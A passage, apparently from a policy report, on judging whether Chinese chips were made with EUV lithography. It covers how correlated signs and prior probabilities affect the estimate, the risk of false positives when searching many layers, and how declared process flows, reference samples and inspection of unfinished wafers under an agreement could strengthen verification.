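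Signs are seldom independent, because one ordinary change in a factory can cause several of them. A new resist, for example, could alter both the roughness of the holes and how their sizes vary. The weight of the second sign therefore depends on how likely it is once the first has appeared.

Suppose the factor of ten comes from the second sign appearing in 50% of EUV chips and 5% of DUV chips. DUV chips that show the first sign often use a new resist, and perhaps 25% of them also show the second. If the figure for EUV chips with the first sign is still 50%, the second sign is only twice as likely under EUV, and the odds rise to 8 to 19.

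| What the second sign adds | Odds after both signs | Probability of EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, ten times likelier under EUV | 40 to 19 | 68% |
| Partly the same cause, twice as likely | 8 to 19 | 30% |
| Nothing new | 4 to 19 | 17% |

Findings from two laboratories aren't necessarily independent either. If both compare a chip with the same TSMC samples, and those differ from SMIC's for reasons unrelated to the light used, both will make the same mistake. It is better to combine evidence from different sources, such as a change in the vias and a shipment of EUV mirror parts, because few innocent explanations would account for both.

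The starting probability matters just as much. An analyst who starts at 1% reaches only 29% after two independent signs of the same strength. For a chip sold in 2026, a starting probability below 5% seems reasonable, because the only known Chinese prototype had apparently not exposed a wafer. For a chip sold in 2030, it might be much higher. Reports about prototypes, suppliers and engineers would therefore affect the final probability about as much as the microscope evidence.

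Searching many layers also produces false signs. If a laboratory compares 30 layers with older chips, and each comparison has an independent 5% chance of showing a spurious difference, the chance of at least one is 79%. An analyst who reports the most suspicious layer without mentioning the other 29 will make the evidence look far stronger than it is. The laboratory would avoid this by choosing the layers and thresholds beforehand, or by checking any suspicious difference on a fresh set of chips.

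### What an agreement could add

If China agreed to restrictions on EUV machines and to checks on them, analysts could get much better evidence than a phone provides. The simplest addition would be a declared process flow, in which the factory lists the machine, the number of exposures and the patterning method for each layer. A laboratory could then test specific claims. For instance, if SMIC declared that it printed a via layer with three DUV masks, the holes should fall into three groups, each with its own small shift.

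This works better for catching mistakes and careless lies than careful ones. A factory with a secret EUV machine could declare a plausible set of DUV masks for a layer it had printed with EUV. The shifts between those masks would be missing, but good alignment could also make them too small to measure. The declaration would still rule out explanations invented later, such as a new resist that the factory hadn't mentioned.

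Reference samples would give inspectors something to compare the chip with. Inspectors could watch the factory print a layer with its declared DUV machines, take some of the wafers and measure how much that layer normally varies. They would need samples from several batches, and new ones whenever the factory changed a resist or an etch. An EUV reference would be harder to get, because the factory says it has no EUV machine. A research institute with both kinds of machine, such as imec, could print the same layout with each, though its resists and etches would differ from SMIC's.

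Wafers taken partway through production would be the most valuable, because pitch is a much stronger test on them than on finished chips. Holes 50 nm apart on a finished chip could come from several DUV exposures, but a single DUV exposure can't print a regular pattern with a pitch below about 76 nm. If an inspector found holes 50 nm apart in resist that had been exposed only once, and ruled out slow methods such as electron-beam writing, that would be close to direct proof of EUV.

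An unfinished wafer has other advantages too:

- The resist is still there, so chemists can check whether it is a type developed for EUV.
- The dies are still together, so inspectors can measure distortion across the whole exposed area.
- The factory has not yet discarded the failures, so inspectors can count missing holes and bridges.

Inspectors would need to choose wafers themselves and stop them after etching, before the factory strips the resist. If only 2% of the wafers went through a hidden machine, inspectors would need a random sample of 149 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. They could measure most of these in the factory's own microscopes and return them to production, but they would have to make sure nobody had tampered with the microscopes.

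SMIC would have strong reasons to refuse, because a complete process flow is among a foundry's most valuable secrets and Reuters' sources say that China classifies the Shenzhen project under national security. Inspectors with enough access to stop wafers could also look for the machine itself. ASML's most advanced EUV systems are about the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tons, and the Shenzhen prototype is many times larger.

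Inspection would cover only the factories China had declared. Chips bought on the open market could help inspectors find undeclared ones. Inspectors would have reason to ask where chips came from if a laboratory found a processor that matched none of the declared processes, or if far more chips were on sale than the declared machines could have made.
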